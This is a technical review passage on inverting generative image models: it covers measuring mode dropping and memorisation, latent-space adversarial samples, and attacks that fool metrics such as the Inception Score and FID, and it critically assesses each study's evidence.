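They inverted photographs of shoes that the models had not seen in training. The reconstruction of a pair of red shoes had no laces. A DCGAN trained on 64-pixel images omitted the heel of a blue shoe, while one trained on 128-pixel images reproduced it. A Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), a variant with a different training objective, reproduced part of that shoe's ankle strap. On CelebA, all three models they tested failed to reproduce faces in profile.

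Creswell and Bharath then used the average squared error on test images to compare models:

| Model | CelebA faces | Shoes | Omniglot characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 0.118 | 0.059 | 0.588 |
| GAN trained with added noise | 0.109 | 0.029 | 0.305 |
| WGAN | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.082 |

The ranking matches the samples. The face GAN trained without noise had visibly collapsed and had the highest error, while the WGAN produced the most varied faces and had the lowest. This supports using the error as a rough measure of what a generator can reproduce.

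A high error on test images does not identify the fault, because it could come from mode collapse, mode dropping or memorisation. Creswell and Bharath call a model "over-fit" if it shows any of the three. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, they trained on 30 alphabets and tested on 20 others. A generator could match its training data perfectly and still fail to produce characters from an unfamiliar alphabet, so the Omniglot errors measure generalisation rather than mode dropping.

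A model may also have a high error because its latent space is hard to search. Creswell and Bharath criticised another team for inverting only generated images, a test that cannot detect what a generator lacks. Generated images are still useful as a control, because an exact solution exists for each. If the search recovers the laces of a generated shoe but not those of a real one, the cause is more likely to be the generator than the search. Creswell and Bharath did not report this control.

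### Counting objects in generated scenes

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used statistics to find which objects a generator underrepresents, then used inversion to see what happens to those objects in individual photographs. They studied scenes because a segmentation network can divide a scene into objects by labeling every pixel with one of 336 object classes. They applied the network to 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training images and compared the average area of each class.

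WGAN-GP, trained on bedrooms, produced too few pixels of beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN matched the training data on these but produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. The Progressive GAN produced too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps in bedrooms, and too few people, cars and fences in pictures of churches.

To summarise the differences in one number, Bau and colleagues applied the formula for FID to the areas of the object classes instead of Inception features. They called the result the Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD). They also compared two random samples of real bedrooms with each other, which shows how much of the distance comes from sampling alone:

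| Images compared with real bedrooms | FSD |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| Another sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 |

StyleGAN's FSD is about four times the sampling error, so its images still differ measurably from the data. Like FID, FSD squares differences in averages, which makes it much more sensitive to large objects than to small ones. A shortfall of one percentage point in the area of beds adds 100 times as much to the first term of the formula as omitting entirely an object that covers 0.1% of the average image. The per-class differences are therefore more useful than the total FSD for finding objects that the generator omits or underproduces.

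The list also doesn't show why an object's average area is low. The average area covered by people halves if they appear half as often, or if they appear as often but cover half the area. The segmentation network may fail to recognise people whom the generator draws badly, so a low average could mean either poor drawing or omission. Distinguishing the two requires looking at images where the object ought to appear.

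### Layer inversion

Bau and colleagues could not simply search for z. On images generated by a 15-layer Progressive GAN of churches, gradient descent, an encoder trained in one piece, and the two combined all gave poor reconstructions, although exact solutions existed. They therefore divided the generator into a few early layers and a group of later layers:

$$G(z)=G_f(g_n(\cdots g_1(z)))$$

Here $g_1$ to $g_n$ are the early layers and $G_f$ is everything after them. Layer inversion searches for features r that make $G_f(r)$ match the photograph. Because r consists of thousands of numbers, this search has much more freedom than a search over the code z.

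The search needs a good starting point, so Bau and colleagues trained a small network $e_i$ to undo each early layer, and another to undo $G_f$. They ran the generator on random codes and recorded each layer's input and output features. Each small network learned to predict a layer's input from its output. A further loss term, with a weight of 0.01, penalised predictions that did not reproduce that output when passed forward through the layer. They then joined the small networks into one encoder, E, and trained it further as a whole.

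For a photograph x, the encoder gives an initial code $z_0=E(x)$. Running $z_0$ through the early layers gives initial features. The program then improves the match by adding a small correction $\delta_i$ after each early layer:

$$r=\delta_n+g_n(\cdots(\delta_2+g_2(\delta_1+g_1(z_0))))$$

$$r^*=\arg\min_r\left(\ell(x,G_f(r))+\lambda\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2\right)$$

The distance ℓ combines pixel differences with differences in an image classifier's features. The penalty, with λ = 1, keeps r close to features that the early layers could plausibly produce.

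On generated images, the encoder estimated z inaccurately, but its estimates of the features after the fourth layer had a 95.5% correlation with the true features. Bau and colleagues reported an accuracy above 99% with the corrections.

They then reconstructed real photographs that contained many pixels of neglected objects. Large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence disappeared from the reconstructions. The generator drew a scene of good quality "as if the object was not part of the scene", rather than blurred people or broken fences. This makes the defect hard to notice in samples, since a viewer of a realistic church has no reason to expect a fence in front of it.

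### Why the later layers set an upper bound

The generator's output is always the output of its later layers applied to some features, so

$$\operatorname{range}(G)\subseteq\operatorname{range}(G_f)$$

If no features make $G_f$ produce a photograph, then no code makes G produce it. Bau and colleagues can therefore search the range of $G_f$, which is larger but easier to search, and still draw a conclusion about the whole generator.

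A perfect reconstruction by layer inversion doesn't show that the full generator can make the image, because the later layers, $G_f$, accept features that the early layers never produce. For example, a generator could take a single number z as its code. Its early layer copies the number to give (z, z), and its later layers set two pixels to those values. The full generator can only make images whose two pixels are equal. But given the features (1, 0), the later layers produce one white pixel and one black one, so layer inversion would reproduce that image perfectly even though no code yields it.

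Bau and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using reconstructions from codes as a lower bound on what the generator can produce. If a fence appears in $G(E(x))$, the generator can produce that fence, but if it appears only in the reconstruction from $G_f$, we don't know whether $G$ can produce it.

The range argument also covers only whole photographs, not kinds of object. If $G_f$ cannot reproduce a photograph of a man in front of a church, it might still be able to generate another man, or the same man in front of a different church. The segmentation statistics help fill this gap by showing that people are too rare in the generator's output. Together, the two tests support the claim that the generator produces too few people and leaves them out of certain scenes, but they do not prove that it can never generate a person.

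The penalty on the corrections weakens the argument further because it confines the search to features near the encoder's estimate, which are only part of the range of $G_f$. A fence could be missing because the features needed to draw it are too far from that estimate. If it were still missing after a search with a smaller λ, the case for omission would be stronger.

### Whether the search works as well on photographs

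Bau and colleagues measured the search's accuracy on 100 generated images and infer from it that large differences between a photograph and its reconstruction are unlikely to come from the search. But each generated image has an exact solution, which needs no corrections if the encoder finds the right code, and the encoder was trained on generated images. A photograph has neither advantage, and because its best features are unknown, no one can measure directly how close the search came to them.

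The 100 generated images are also a weak test of how well the search handles people, because the generator draws so few. For the same reason, the encoder's training images contained few people, so it may encode them badly. A poor search could therefore lose the same objects as a poor generator, which makes the agreement between the reconstructions and the segmentation statistics weaker evidence than it seems that the generator is at fault.

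Some objects may be hard to reconstruct regardless of what the generator has learned. *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025) used a different inversion method and found that photographs were typically hard to invert if they had fine texture, complex scenes, motion blur or objects that hid others. Centred objects on plain backgrounds were easier. A fence, for example, has fine, regular detail and partly hides whatever is behind it.

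A better control would use the rare generated churches that include people. The segmentation network could find them by selecting the images with the most pixels of people from a large random sample. An investigator could then invert those images and check whether the people survive. If they did, their disappearance from real photographs would be good evidence that the generator is responsible for the omission. If people vanished even from the generated images, the search would be the cause.

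The results still suggest that the generator itself omits large figures. The reconstructions preserve much of the layout of the training and held-out photographs, so the search does not fail altogether. A large figure also covers many pixels, so removing it raises the error that the search minimises. The evidence is weaker for thin or small objects, which the search can miss with little increase in error.

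### Recovery errors as a test of memorisation

Inversion can also show whether a generator has copied its training images. The usual test compares a generated image with the nearest training image, but Webster and colleagues point out that this can miss a flipped copy. They instead started with real photographs and searched for the closest image the generator could make to each one. A generator that has memorised its training photographs should reproduce them more accurately than photographs of the same kind that it was not trained on.

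For each set of photographs, they took the median of the squared errors, called the median recovery error (MRE), and calculated

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\mathrm{MRE}_{\text{held-out}}-\mathrm{MRE}_{\text{training}}}{\mathrm{MRE}_{\text{held-out}}}$$

A gap near zero means the generator reproduces both sets about equally well, while a gap near 1 means its errors on training photographs are tiny compared with its errors on the other set. Webster and colleagues also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the full distributions of errors, and treated a p-value below 1% as a sign of overfitting.

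To check that the method could detect memorisation, they applied it to generative latent optimisation (GLO), which trains a generator without a discriminator to reproduce each training photograph from its own fixed code. They also tested an autoencoder GAN, which combines a reconstruction loss with an adversarial one. For this model they used its own encoder instead of a search. The gaps on celebrity faces were:

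| Training photographs | GLO | Autoencoder GAN | Three ordinary GANs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 97% | 90% | not trained |
| 1,024 | 76% | 27% | not trained |
| 8,192 | 17.5% | 16% | not trained |
| 26,000 | 4% | 2% | 1% to 2% |

The test clearly detects memorisation when the training set is small. GLO trained on 128 faces had a median error 33 times higher on held-out photographs than on training ones. FID did not reveal this memorisation. The test also detected overfitting in CycleGAN, which learns to translate images from one domain to another and back. Its gap between training and held-out error was 26% even with 4,096 training photographs.

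Webster and colleagues conclude that overfitting is undetectable in ordinary GANs but detectable in models with a reconstruction loss. The size of the training set could explain much of this contrast. They could not train good GANs on very small sets, and with 26,000 training photographs, the test results in the table show no overfitting in GLO or the autoencoder GAN either.

The test may also miss a few copied images among many. If a GAN had memorised 100 of its 26,000 training faces, those faces would shift the distribution of errors by at most 0.4 percentage points, and the median would hardly move. The test can also miss copied objects. Webster and colleagues recognised the Eiffel Tower in images from a GAN trained on photographs of towers. If the held-out set contains other photographs of the Eiffel Tower, a generator that has memorised it may reproduce the training and held-out images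 equally well.

A null result means nothing if the search does not work, as happened when Webster and colleagues tested a DCGAN trained on bedrooms. The median error was 0.0706 on training photographs, 0.0710 on held-out ones, and 0.0703 on images the DCGAN had generated itself. Since the search could not reproduce even the DCGAN's own images, it could hardly have detected copied photographs. It also recovered none of the images generated by a Progressive GAN trained on bedrooms. The researchers excluded such models from their analysis.

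*GAN-Leaks* (2019) used the comparison in a privacy attack that tries to determine whether a particular photograph was in the training set. According to *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023), the attack treats a small reconstruction error as a sign of membership. A complicated photograph may have a large error even if it was in the training set, so *GAN-Leaks* corrects for how hard each image is to reconstruct. The corrected attack was accurate on training sets of fewer than 1,000 images, which is consistent with the gap shrinking in larger sets.

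### What recent work changes

Modern GANs reach much better FID scores than the models in these experiments, but inverting real images still produces large errors. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (Friedman and Weiss, 2024) tested several of them, including a StyleGAN-XL with an FID of 1.94 on ImageNet. Each search started from the closest of about 500 generated images and was repeated about four times. This usually recovered generated images almost exactly, but the error on training images was about ten times higher. For a photograph of a bird, the search typically returned a realistic picture of a different bird.

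Friedman and Weiss conclude that GANs misrepresent almost all parts of the data distribution. Failing to reproduce a particular photograph of a bird is weak evidence for this, because a generator reaches only a thin surface in the space of images. It could match every species, pose and background in the right proportions and still miss every training photograph. But if nearly every photograph fails, the failure of one that contains a person is little evidence about how well the generator represents people, so an investigator needs to compare it with similar photographs without people.

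They also found that squared error can be misleading about whether the main object was reproduced. When a GAN trained only on birds reconstructed photographs of cars, it often kept the background and removed the car, yet the error for many of these photographs was about as low as for photographs of birds. The average errors that Creswell and Bharath used to rank models may also depend heavily on backgrounds.

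Rongier and Peeters (2025), in *Towards geological inference with process-based and deep generative modeling, part 2*, give a clear example of a search that missed existing solutions. They trained GANs on 20,000 simulated river deposits and used three held-out simulations as targets. They then searched for codes whose outputs matched the proportion of coarse sediment measured in 4, 8 or 20 wells. Because the same simulator had produced the training data and the targets, they set a strict limit of 1% on the average error. Gradient descent on the code never met this limit. The three other methods they tried did meet it for the most typical target with four wells, so suitable codes existed in that case.

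Errors were larger when there were more wells and when the target was rarer. The hardest target had a river belt away from the centre, which was rare in the training data. Rongier and Peeters suspect that similar deposits lie scattered across latent space, which would make rare ones especially hard to find. Three GANs with the same architecture but different starting weights had completely different local patterns of error, so a search that fails in one trained model may succeed in another. Altering the generator's weights for each target reduced the errors to acceptable levels, but this does not show that the original generator could have matched the targets.

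The same difficulty affects much current work on inversion, which is usually done to edit photographs. The survey *Image Inversion* (2025) describes a trade-off between matching a photograph closely and being able to edit it afterwards. Pivotal tuning, a common method, adjusts the generator's weights to fit each photograph. *Condition Matters in Full-head 3D GANs* (2026) used it to compare several GANs on 100 photographs of people, and every model gave a realistic reconstruction from the original viewpoint. Because pivotal tuning retrains the generator on the photograph, these reconstructions reveal little about what the generator had learned before, and testing that requires keeping the weights fixed.

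Editing a photograph with a diffusion model often requires first recovering the noise that would generate it, which has made inversion a current problem again. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) found that photographs without much fine detail gave noise with visible structure, unlike the random noise from which the model normally starts. A good reconstruction from such noise is evidence that the model can generate the image, but not that it usually generates similar ones. *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* (2026) examines why searches for this noise fail at settings that make the model follow its text prompt closely. Total prompt strength did not fully explain the failures, so the study tests whether local instability causes them by relaxing the setting only at steps where the search does not converge.

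Layer inversion is still used to explain mode collapse. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, a 2025 survey, describes omitting whole object classes as a general tendency of GANs, although Bau and colleagues inverted only Progressive GANs.

*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) extends the segmentation statistics by replacing the 336 object classes with 32,000 visual concepts that a network learned from image features without labels. The researchers generated images from the captions of real photographs and compared how strongly each concept was present in the generated images and the photographs. In images from four text-to-image diffusion models, some concepts, such as bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, were too weak, while others, such as palm trees and wooden backgrounds,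 were too strong. This method can reveal gaps that no one thought to list, including missing textures and backgrounds. However, like the segmentation network, the feature network may respond differently to a badly drawn object than to a real one, so a low score for bird feeders could mean that the model omits them or draws them poorly.

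## Adversarial samples from latent search

Inversion normally starts with an image that the generator ought to be able to make, but the same search works with any target. An investigator can give a face generator a photograph of a shoe and see how close it gets. It is also possible to search without a target, for codes whose outputs get a high score from a discriminator or a wrong label from a classifier. Researchers call the results of all these searches adversarial samples or adversarial examples, but they expose faults in different networks:

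| Result of the search | Network at fault |
|---|---|
| A code that makes the generator produce an out-of-domain sample, meaning an output unlike its kind of training data | The generator |
| An output that a discriminator or metric rates highly and people do not | The discriminator, or the network behind the metric |
| A realistic output that a separate classifier labels wrongly | The classifier |

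Someone who has used a GAN to find adversarial samples may therefore have found nothing wrong with the GAN.

### Out-of-domain samples from ordinary-looking codes

Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, tested whether generators can reproduce images unrelated to their training data. They trained DCGANs on CIFAR-10, on the house numbers of SVHN, and on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds. They used 128 target images of 32×32 pixels, choosing 32 at random from each of four other collections of handwritten characters, celebrity faces, shoes, and photographs of objects outside CIFAR-10's ten classes.

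For each target x, they searched for the code that minimised

$$L(x,z)=\mathrm{MSE}\big(x,G(z)\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\omega_i\,\big(m_i(z)-\mu_i\big)^2$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. The sum is a penalty that makes the code look like a draw from the prior. Here $m_i(z)$ is the i-th moment of the code, meaning the average of the i-th powers of its coordinates, $\mu_i$ is the expected value of that moment under the prior, and $\omega_i$ is a weight. For a Gaussian prior, they matched the first four moments, whose expected values are 0, 1, 0 and 3.

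The penalty reflects the threat that Pasquini and colleagues had in mind. Suppose that a website runs a generator on codes that visitors supply. An attacker could submit a code that produces an offensive picture, and the site might try to prevent this by testing every code before using it. Pasquini and colleagues applied the Anderson–Darling test, which checks whether a code's coordinates are distributed like draws from the prior. With a Gaussian prior, every code they found passed. The average errors were:

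| Training set | 100-number code | 256-number code | 512-number code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0106 | 0.0051 | 0.0037 |
| SVHN | 0.0186 | 0.0114 | 0.0095 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.0631 | 0.0529 | 0.0437 |

An error of 0.0037 corresponds to a typical difference of about 6% of the brightness range, and the CIFAR-10 generator's copies of faces and shoes were easy to recognise. The ColorMNIST generator failed to reproduce the targets. Removing the penalty lowered the CIFAR-10 errors only to 0.0089, 0.0039 and 0.0027, so using a code that passed the test reduced the attacker's accuracy only a little.

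The attack also worked when the defender fixed the class of image to be generated. Pasquini and colleagues trained AC-GANs, whose generators receive a class label along with the code, and found a code for every target under each of the ten labels. A generator set to produce ships could therefore produce a face, although the errors were higher (0.0091 for CIFAR-10 with codes of 512 numbers).

### Why passing the test does not make a code likely

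These results concern the generator's range, not how often it produces such images.

Matching four moments imposes only four conditions on a code with 512 numbers, which leaves the search free to vary the code in 508 other dimensions. The Anderson–Darling test does not restrict the code's location any more tightly, because it ignores the order of the coordinates. Shuffling the 512 numbers leaves the test result unchanged but may change the image completely, and there are about $10^{1166}$ ways to shuffle them. The test can reject a code whose values are too large or too uniform, but it does not measure what the image shows.

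The forged codes also passed the test more consistently than genuine codes would. Pasquini and colleagues set the test to reject 5% of genuine codes, so 128 genuine codes would all pass only about once in 700 attempts. A defender who looked at many codes together could notice that none had failed. As another defence, Pasquini and colleagues suggest checking the generated image.

A calculation with angles shows how rarely random sampling would reach one of these codes. The chance that a random d-number Gaussian code lies within an angle α of a given code is at most

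$$P(\theta\leq\alpha)\leq\tfrac{1}{2}(\sin\alpha)^{d-1}$$

for any α up to 90 degrees. With 512 numbers and an angle of 26 degrees, this is below $10^{-180}$. Even with 100 numbers it is below $10^{-35}$. So if the copy of a shoe survived every change of up to 26 degrees in its code, random sampling would still never find that part of latent space.

However, this alone does not make the shoe rarer than a ship. The same limit applies to the code of any particular ship, since every small region of a 512-dimensional space is improbable. Ships are common because a vast number of regions produce them, and together these regions hold a noticeable share of the prior's probability. To compare shoes with ships, an investigator has to draw random samples and count how many show each, because one successful search gives no estimate of the total probability of all the codes that produce shoes.

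### Knowledge or flexibility

CIFAR-10 contains no shoes, so a generator trained on it might be able to copy a shoe only because its layers are flexible enough to fit any small picture. A 32×32 colour image contains 3,072 values, and the largest codes that Pasquini and colleagues used contain 512 numbers, one for every six values. A fair control would be to fit the same targets with 512 smooth wave patterns, like those in JPEG compression, which require no training. If the wave patterns fit the targets as well as the generator did, the search would provide no evidence about what the generator had learned.

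The flexibility of the layers cannot be the whole explanation, because the same DCGAN architecture gave very different errors on the three training sets. Pasquini and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the training images are, since errors were lower for training sets with higher entropy, a measure of that variety. Three training sets are too few to make this more than a plausible guess. Architecture also matters. Generators built from residual networks, in which shortcuts carry features past some layers, resisted the attack even when trained on CIFAR-10.

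Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, took up the question with a much larger model. They searched for codes that would make a StyleGAN trained on human faces reproduce 25 images of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings. Searches in W gave poor results, so they used the extended space W+, which raises the number of values to choose from 512 to 9,216. The search minimised a combination of pixel differences and differences in an image classifier's features, and took 5,000 steps per image. Starting from the average vector $\bar w$, the average results were:

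| Kind of image | Final error (Abdal and colleagues' units) | Distance of the code from $\bar w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Human face | 0.31 | 31 |
| Cat | 0.75 | 71 |
| Dog | 0.92 | 75 |
| Car | 1.39 | 83 |
| Painting | 3.53 | 104 |

The face model reproduced cars and cats less accurately than faces, but they were still recognisable. This evidently required the extra freedom of W+, but that freedom was not enough on its own, because a network with random weights gave much worse results in the same space. Training on faces had therefore taught the generator something that also helps it generate images of cars.

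Abdal and colleagues then interpolated between the codes. Straight paths between two embedded faces gave good faces throughout. Paths between two non-faces failed, and when the ends were of different kinds, the contours of human faces appeared in between. They conjectured that the early layers still produce the structure of a face, which the later layers cover until it is unrecognisable. Exchanging codes between images supported this. The vectors for the last nine layers transferred colours and textures, but those for the first nine did not reliably preserve the structure of a non-face.

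On this account, the generator has learned to draw edges, colours and textures that many kinds of picture share, and the search combines them into a car. It has not learned a concept of a car, meaning a set of nearby codes that give other cars. Abdal and colleagues similarly concluded that only the embeddings of faces were "semantically meaningful". Pasquini and colleagues saw the same pattern in a Progressive GAN trained on faces, where a path between two out-of-domain codes never passed through a recognisable face.

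Even among faces, the accuracy of a reconstruction in W+ doesn't reliably show what the model has learned. When Abdal and colleagues removed the nose from a photograph, the generator reproduced a face without a nose. It was less accurate with an ordinary face shifted 140 pixels to the right, for which the error was 0.78, about the same as for a picture of a cat. The training faces were all aligned, so the model's knowledge of faces seems to depend on their position in the image. StyleGANs trained on cars and on cats also gave poorer embeddings than the face model, but they worked at lower resolution, and Abdal and colleagues suspected that the training photographs were worse.

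### Attacks through an encoder

In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) attacked variational autoencoders and VAE-GANs, which add a discriminator to an autoencoder. Both kinds of model have an encoder as well as a generator. In the paper's example, two people save bandwidth by sending each other latent codes instead of pictures. An attacker gives the sender a picture of a kitten with changes too small to notice. The sender's encoder turns it into a code, and the receiver's generator turns the code into a request to send money to the attacker's bank account.

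In one version of the attack, the attacker encodes the picture they want the receiver to see, then adjusts the kitten's pixels until its code is close to that picture's code, while limiting the visible change. Another version trains a classifier on the latent codes and searches for changes that give the desired label. This second version tended to produce worse pictures because the classifier was sometimes confident about codes far from any that real images produce.

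Kos and colleagues assumed that the generator could already produce the kind of image the attacker wanted, so their experiments do not show that a generator can produce out-of-domain samples. Their attack succeeds when the encoder gives an image, such as a picture of a kitten, the wrong latent code. The generator then correctly draws what that code describes. A plain GAN has no encoder to attack in this way.

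### Images that fool the metrics

Metrics such as FID rely on a trained image classifier, and small changes to an image can mislead such classifiers. The Inception Score is an especially easy target. It is

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\,|\,x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

where $p(y\,|\,x)$ contains the probabilities that the Inception network gives to its 1,000 classes for image x, and $p(y)$ is their average over all images. The score is high when the network is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. Its maximum is 1,000.

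In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) came close to that maximum with unrealistic images. They started with random noise and changed the pixels in 100 small steps, each of which raised the network's confidence in a chosen class. They chose class 1 for the first image, class 2 for the next, and so on through all 1,000. The resulting images scored 986. When they started instead from the outputs of a Wasserstein GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the images scored 900, compared with about 10 for real CIFAR-10 photographs, but looked no more natural than before the changes.

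Barratt and Sharma give a simple example of why confidence is the wrong goal. In it, real data come equally often from two overlapping Gaussians, centred at −1 and 1, and an ideal classifier predicts which Gaussian each value came from. The real data get a mediocre score because values near zero are ambiguous. A generator that produced only huge positive and negative numbers would get a perfect score, although such numbers almost never occur in the data.

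FID compares generated images with real ones, but it can be manipulated. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, adjusted random noise until each image had nearly the same Inception features as an ImageNet photograph. The images still looked like noise, yet their FID was 1.05, better than StyleGAN-XL's 1.94. The researchers also raised the FID of real ImageNet photographs from 0 to about 7,900 by changing each pixel value by at most 0.01, too little to see.

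In these experiments, Barratt and Sharma edited pixels directly, as did Alfarra and colleagues, so the final images probably lie outside the range of any GAN. Barratt and Sharma's 900-point images started as GAN outputs, but the generator might not be able to produce the edited versions. The results show that a high score does not guarantee realistic images, but not that any trained GAN's score is misleading.

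Alfarra and colleagues therefore carried out a second attack within the latent space of StyleGAN2. For each random code z, they searched for a change δ that moved the output's features as far as possible from those of a real photograph $x_r$:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_\delta\|f(G(z+\delta))-f(x_r)\|$$

Here f gives the Inception features. Without truncation, the attack raised FID from 2.65 to 31.68, and the generator produced images with obvious artefacts. With truncation at ψ = 0.7, it raised FID from about 21 to 34, but the images still looked good, so the increase came from changes that viewers would hardly mind.

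Truncation makes images look better but reduces their variety, and a measure of the distance between two distributions should penalise the loss of variety. Alfarra and colleagues, however, count it as a failure of FID that truncated images have a worse FID than untruncated ones.

The artefacts are weak evidence about StyleGAN2's ordinary output, because the search placed no limit on δ. Alfarra and colleagues justified this by showing that codes drawn from other distributions, such as a Gaussian with a shifted mean, still gave good faces, but they made those faces with truncation at 0.5, which hides many defects. An adversarially optimised code is also quite unlike a random draw from a shifted Gaussian.

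As a remedy, they replaced the Inception network with a version trained to resist small changes to its input. The new metric, R-FID, rose only to 4.5 when they repeated the attack on ImageNet photographs with changes of 0.01. Searching StyleGAN2's latent space raised R-FID only when the images became visibly much worse. This suggests that, under attack, R-FID follows visible quality more closely than FID does. StyleGAN2's normal output has an R-FID of 114 and an FID of 2.65, but the two metrics have different scales, so these scores can't be compared directly.

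### Whether a generator fools its own discriminator

A GAN's generator is trained only to get good scores from the discriminator. Odena (2019), in *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks*, asked whether the generator might learn to exploit the discriminator's blind spots instead of making better images. Suppose the discriminator correctly classifies a generated image G(z) as fake, but a tiny change p would make it classify G(z) + p as real. The next update to the generator could then make it produce G(z) + p, an "accidental attack" that improves the score without improving the image.

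Odena gives three reasons to think this is less likely than a deliberate attack. The generator usually gets only one update before the discriminator changes, whereas attacks on classifiers typically take tens of steps. Each update also uses a new batch of codes, so a trick has to work for many images. Training adjusts the generator's weights, which gives much less control over individual pixels than an attacker has. Odena considers none of these decisive and leaves the question open.

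Latent search offers a partial test. An investigator can take a trained GAN, move random codes in whatever direction raises the discriminator's score, and see whether the images improve. If they get worse, the discriminator has blind spots within the generator's range. Li, Mo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generative Adversarial Networks via Adversarial Learning in Latent Space*, made such moves to get better samples. Their method, AdvLatGAN-z, repeats the step

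$$z\leftarrow z-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_z\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\Big)$$

which changes every coordinate by ε in the direction that makes the image look more real to D. After 20 steps with ε = 0.05, FID on STL-10 had improved for all three GANs they tried:

| GAN | FID for random codes | FID after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 58.7 | 54.9 |
| WGAN-GP | 35.7 | 27.1 |
| SNGAN (a GAN with spectral normalisation) | 37.1 | 31.9 |

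FID uses a different network from the discriminator, so the discriminator's higher scores probably reflect real improvements. The method also repaired six defective StyleGAN2 images, including a cat with a missing ear and two animal bodies that shared a head. Li and colleagues hand-picked these images, but the repairs make it less likely that both networks made the same error.

The discriminator is a less reliable guide over longer distances. Large steps improved FID quickly, but further steps could make the results unstable. This might be because the search had begun to exploit the discriminator, or because the codes had moved too far from those used in training. If twenty steps of 0.05 all went the same way, each coordinate would change by 1, which is one standard deviation of a Gaussian prior, and the code would move a distance equal to its typical length.

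The better FID also applies only to images generated from the adjusted codes. The generator has not changed, so its images from random codes are the same quality as before.

### Searching for poor codes during training

Li and colleagues also used latent search to improve the generator. Their method, AdvLatGAN-qua, applies a similar step to the codes used in each discriminator update, so the discriminator trains on more convincing fakes. On CIFAR-10, it improved the FID of all seven GANs they tested, including WGAN-GP's from 24.7 to 22.6. On ImageNet, it improved SNGAN's FID from 98.3 to 79.1. Adjusting the codes again after training lowered these scores to 16.6 for WGAN-GP and 74.6 for SNGAN.

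A third variant, AdvLatGAN-div, looks for codes that the generator handles badly. It builds on MSGAN, a method that discourages mode collapse by rewarding the generator when two random codes give different images. Most random pairs already do, so training on them teaches the generator little. AdvLatGAN-div takes a random code $z_0$ and searches for a partner that shows the problem at its worst:

$$z^*=\arg\min_{\|z-z_0\|_\infty\leq\epsilon}\frac{d_I\big(G(c,z_0),G(c,z)\big)}{d_z(z_0,z)}$$

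Here c is the class label, $d_I$ is the distance between the images, and $d_z$ is the distance between the codes. A small ratio means the code has changed a lot and the image very little. On CIFAR-10, the search found pairs with an average ratio of 0.24. Searching for the largest ratio instead gave 4.02, so the generator was about 17 times as sensitive to some changes in the code as to others.

This search tests for intra-mode collapse locally. For very small steps, the lowest ratio is the smallest singular value of the Jacobian. The partner must lie near $z_0$, so the search cannot find two distant regions that produce the same face.

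Training on these pairs raised coverage from 0.455 to 0.514 on STL-10 and improved FID from 67.8 to 65.1. On CIFAR-10, coverage rose only from 0.828 to 0.844, while FID improved from 30.2 to 27.1. The baseline is ordinary MSGAN, which already rewards variety, so the gains come from choosing harder pairs. They are modest, but they suggest that the near-duplicates found by latent search reflect a real lack of variety in the output.

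### Realistic images that a classifier gets wrong

An investigator can also treat the generator as a trustworthy source of images and use it to test another network. Most attacks on classifiers add a faint pattern to a photograph, which seldom resembles anything a camera would record. Zhao and colleagues searched latent space instead, so that the altered image would still look natural, in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017). They trained a Wasserstein GAN and an inverter, a network I that estimates the code of a given image x. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) writes their search as

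$$\min_z\|z-I(x)\|\quad\text{such that}\quad f(G(z))\neq f(x)$$

where f(x) is the label that the classifier gives to x. The search finds the smallest change to the code that changes the label.

One of Zhao and colleagues' two procedures tries random codes near I(x) and widens the search until the label changes. The other starts with a wide search and then narrows it, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that it is about four times as fast, with similar results. Both need only the classifier's labels, so they work on a classifier whose weights are secret. For handwritten digits, the changes appeared around the strokes rather than as noise scattered over the image. Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to text, including machine translation.

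A later survey, also called *Adversarial Examples* (2018), notes that such samples can help evaluate a classifier without labelled data. If x and G(z) show the same digit but the classifier gives them different labels, at least one label must be wrong. But a step in latent space can turn a 1 into a 7, in which case both labels may be right, so someone still has to check whether the two images show the same digit.

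Song and colleagues dropped the starting image in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018). They counted any legitimate image as adversarial if the classifier's label differed from the one a person would give. To find such images, they used an AC-GAN and assumed that, ideally, its output for class y always looks like class y. Every code for which the classifier answers something other than y would then be a mistake by the classifier. *AT-GAN* (2019) gives their full objective as

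$$\min_z\;\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\big)-\lambda_2\log C\big(y\,|\,G(z,y)\big)-\max_{y'\neq y}\log f\big(y'\,|\,G(z,y)\big)$$

The first term keeps each of the code's m coordinates within about ε of a random starting code $z^0$. The middle term requires a second classifier, C, to classify the image as y. The last term makes the target classifier f confident in some wrong label.

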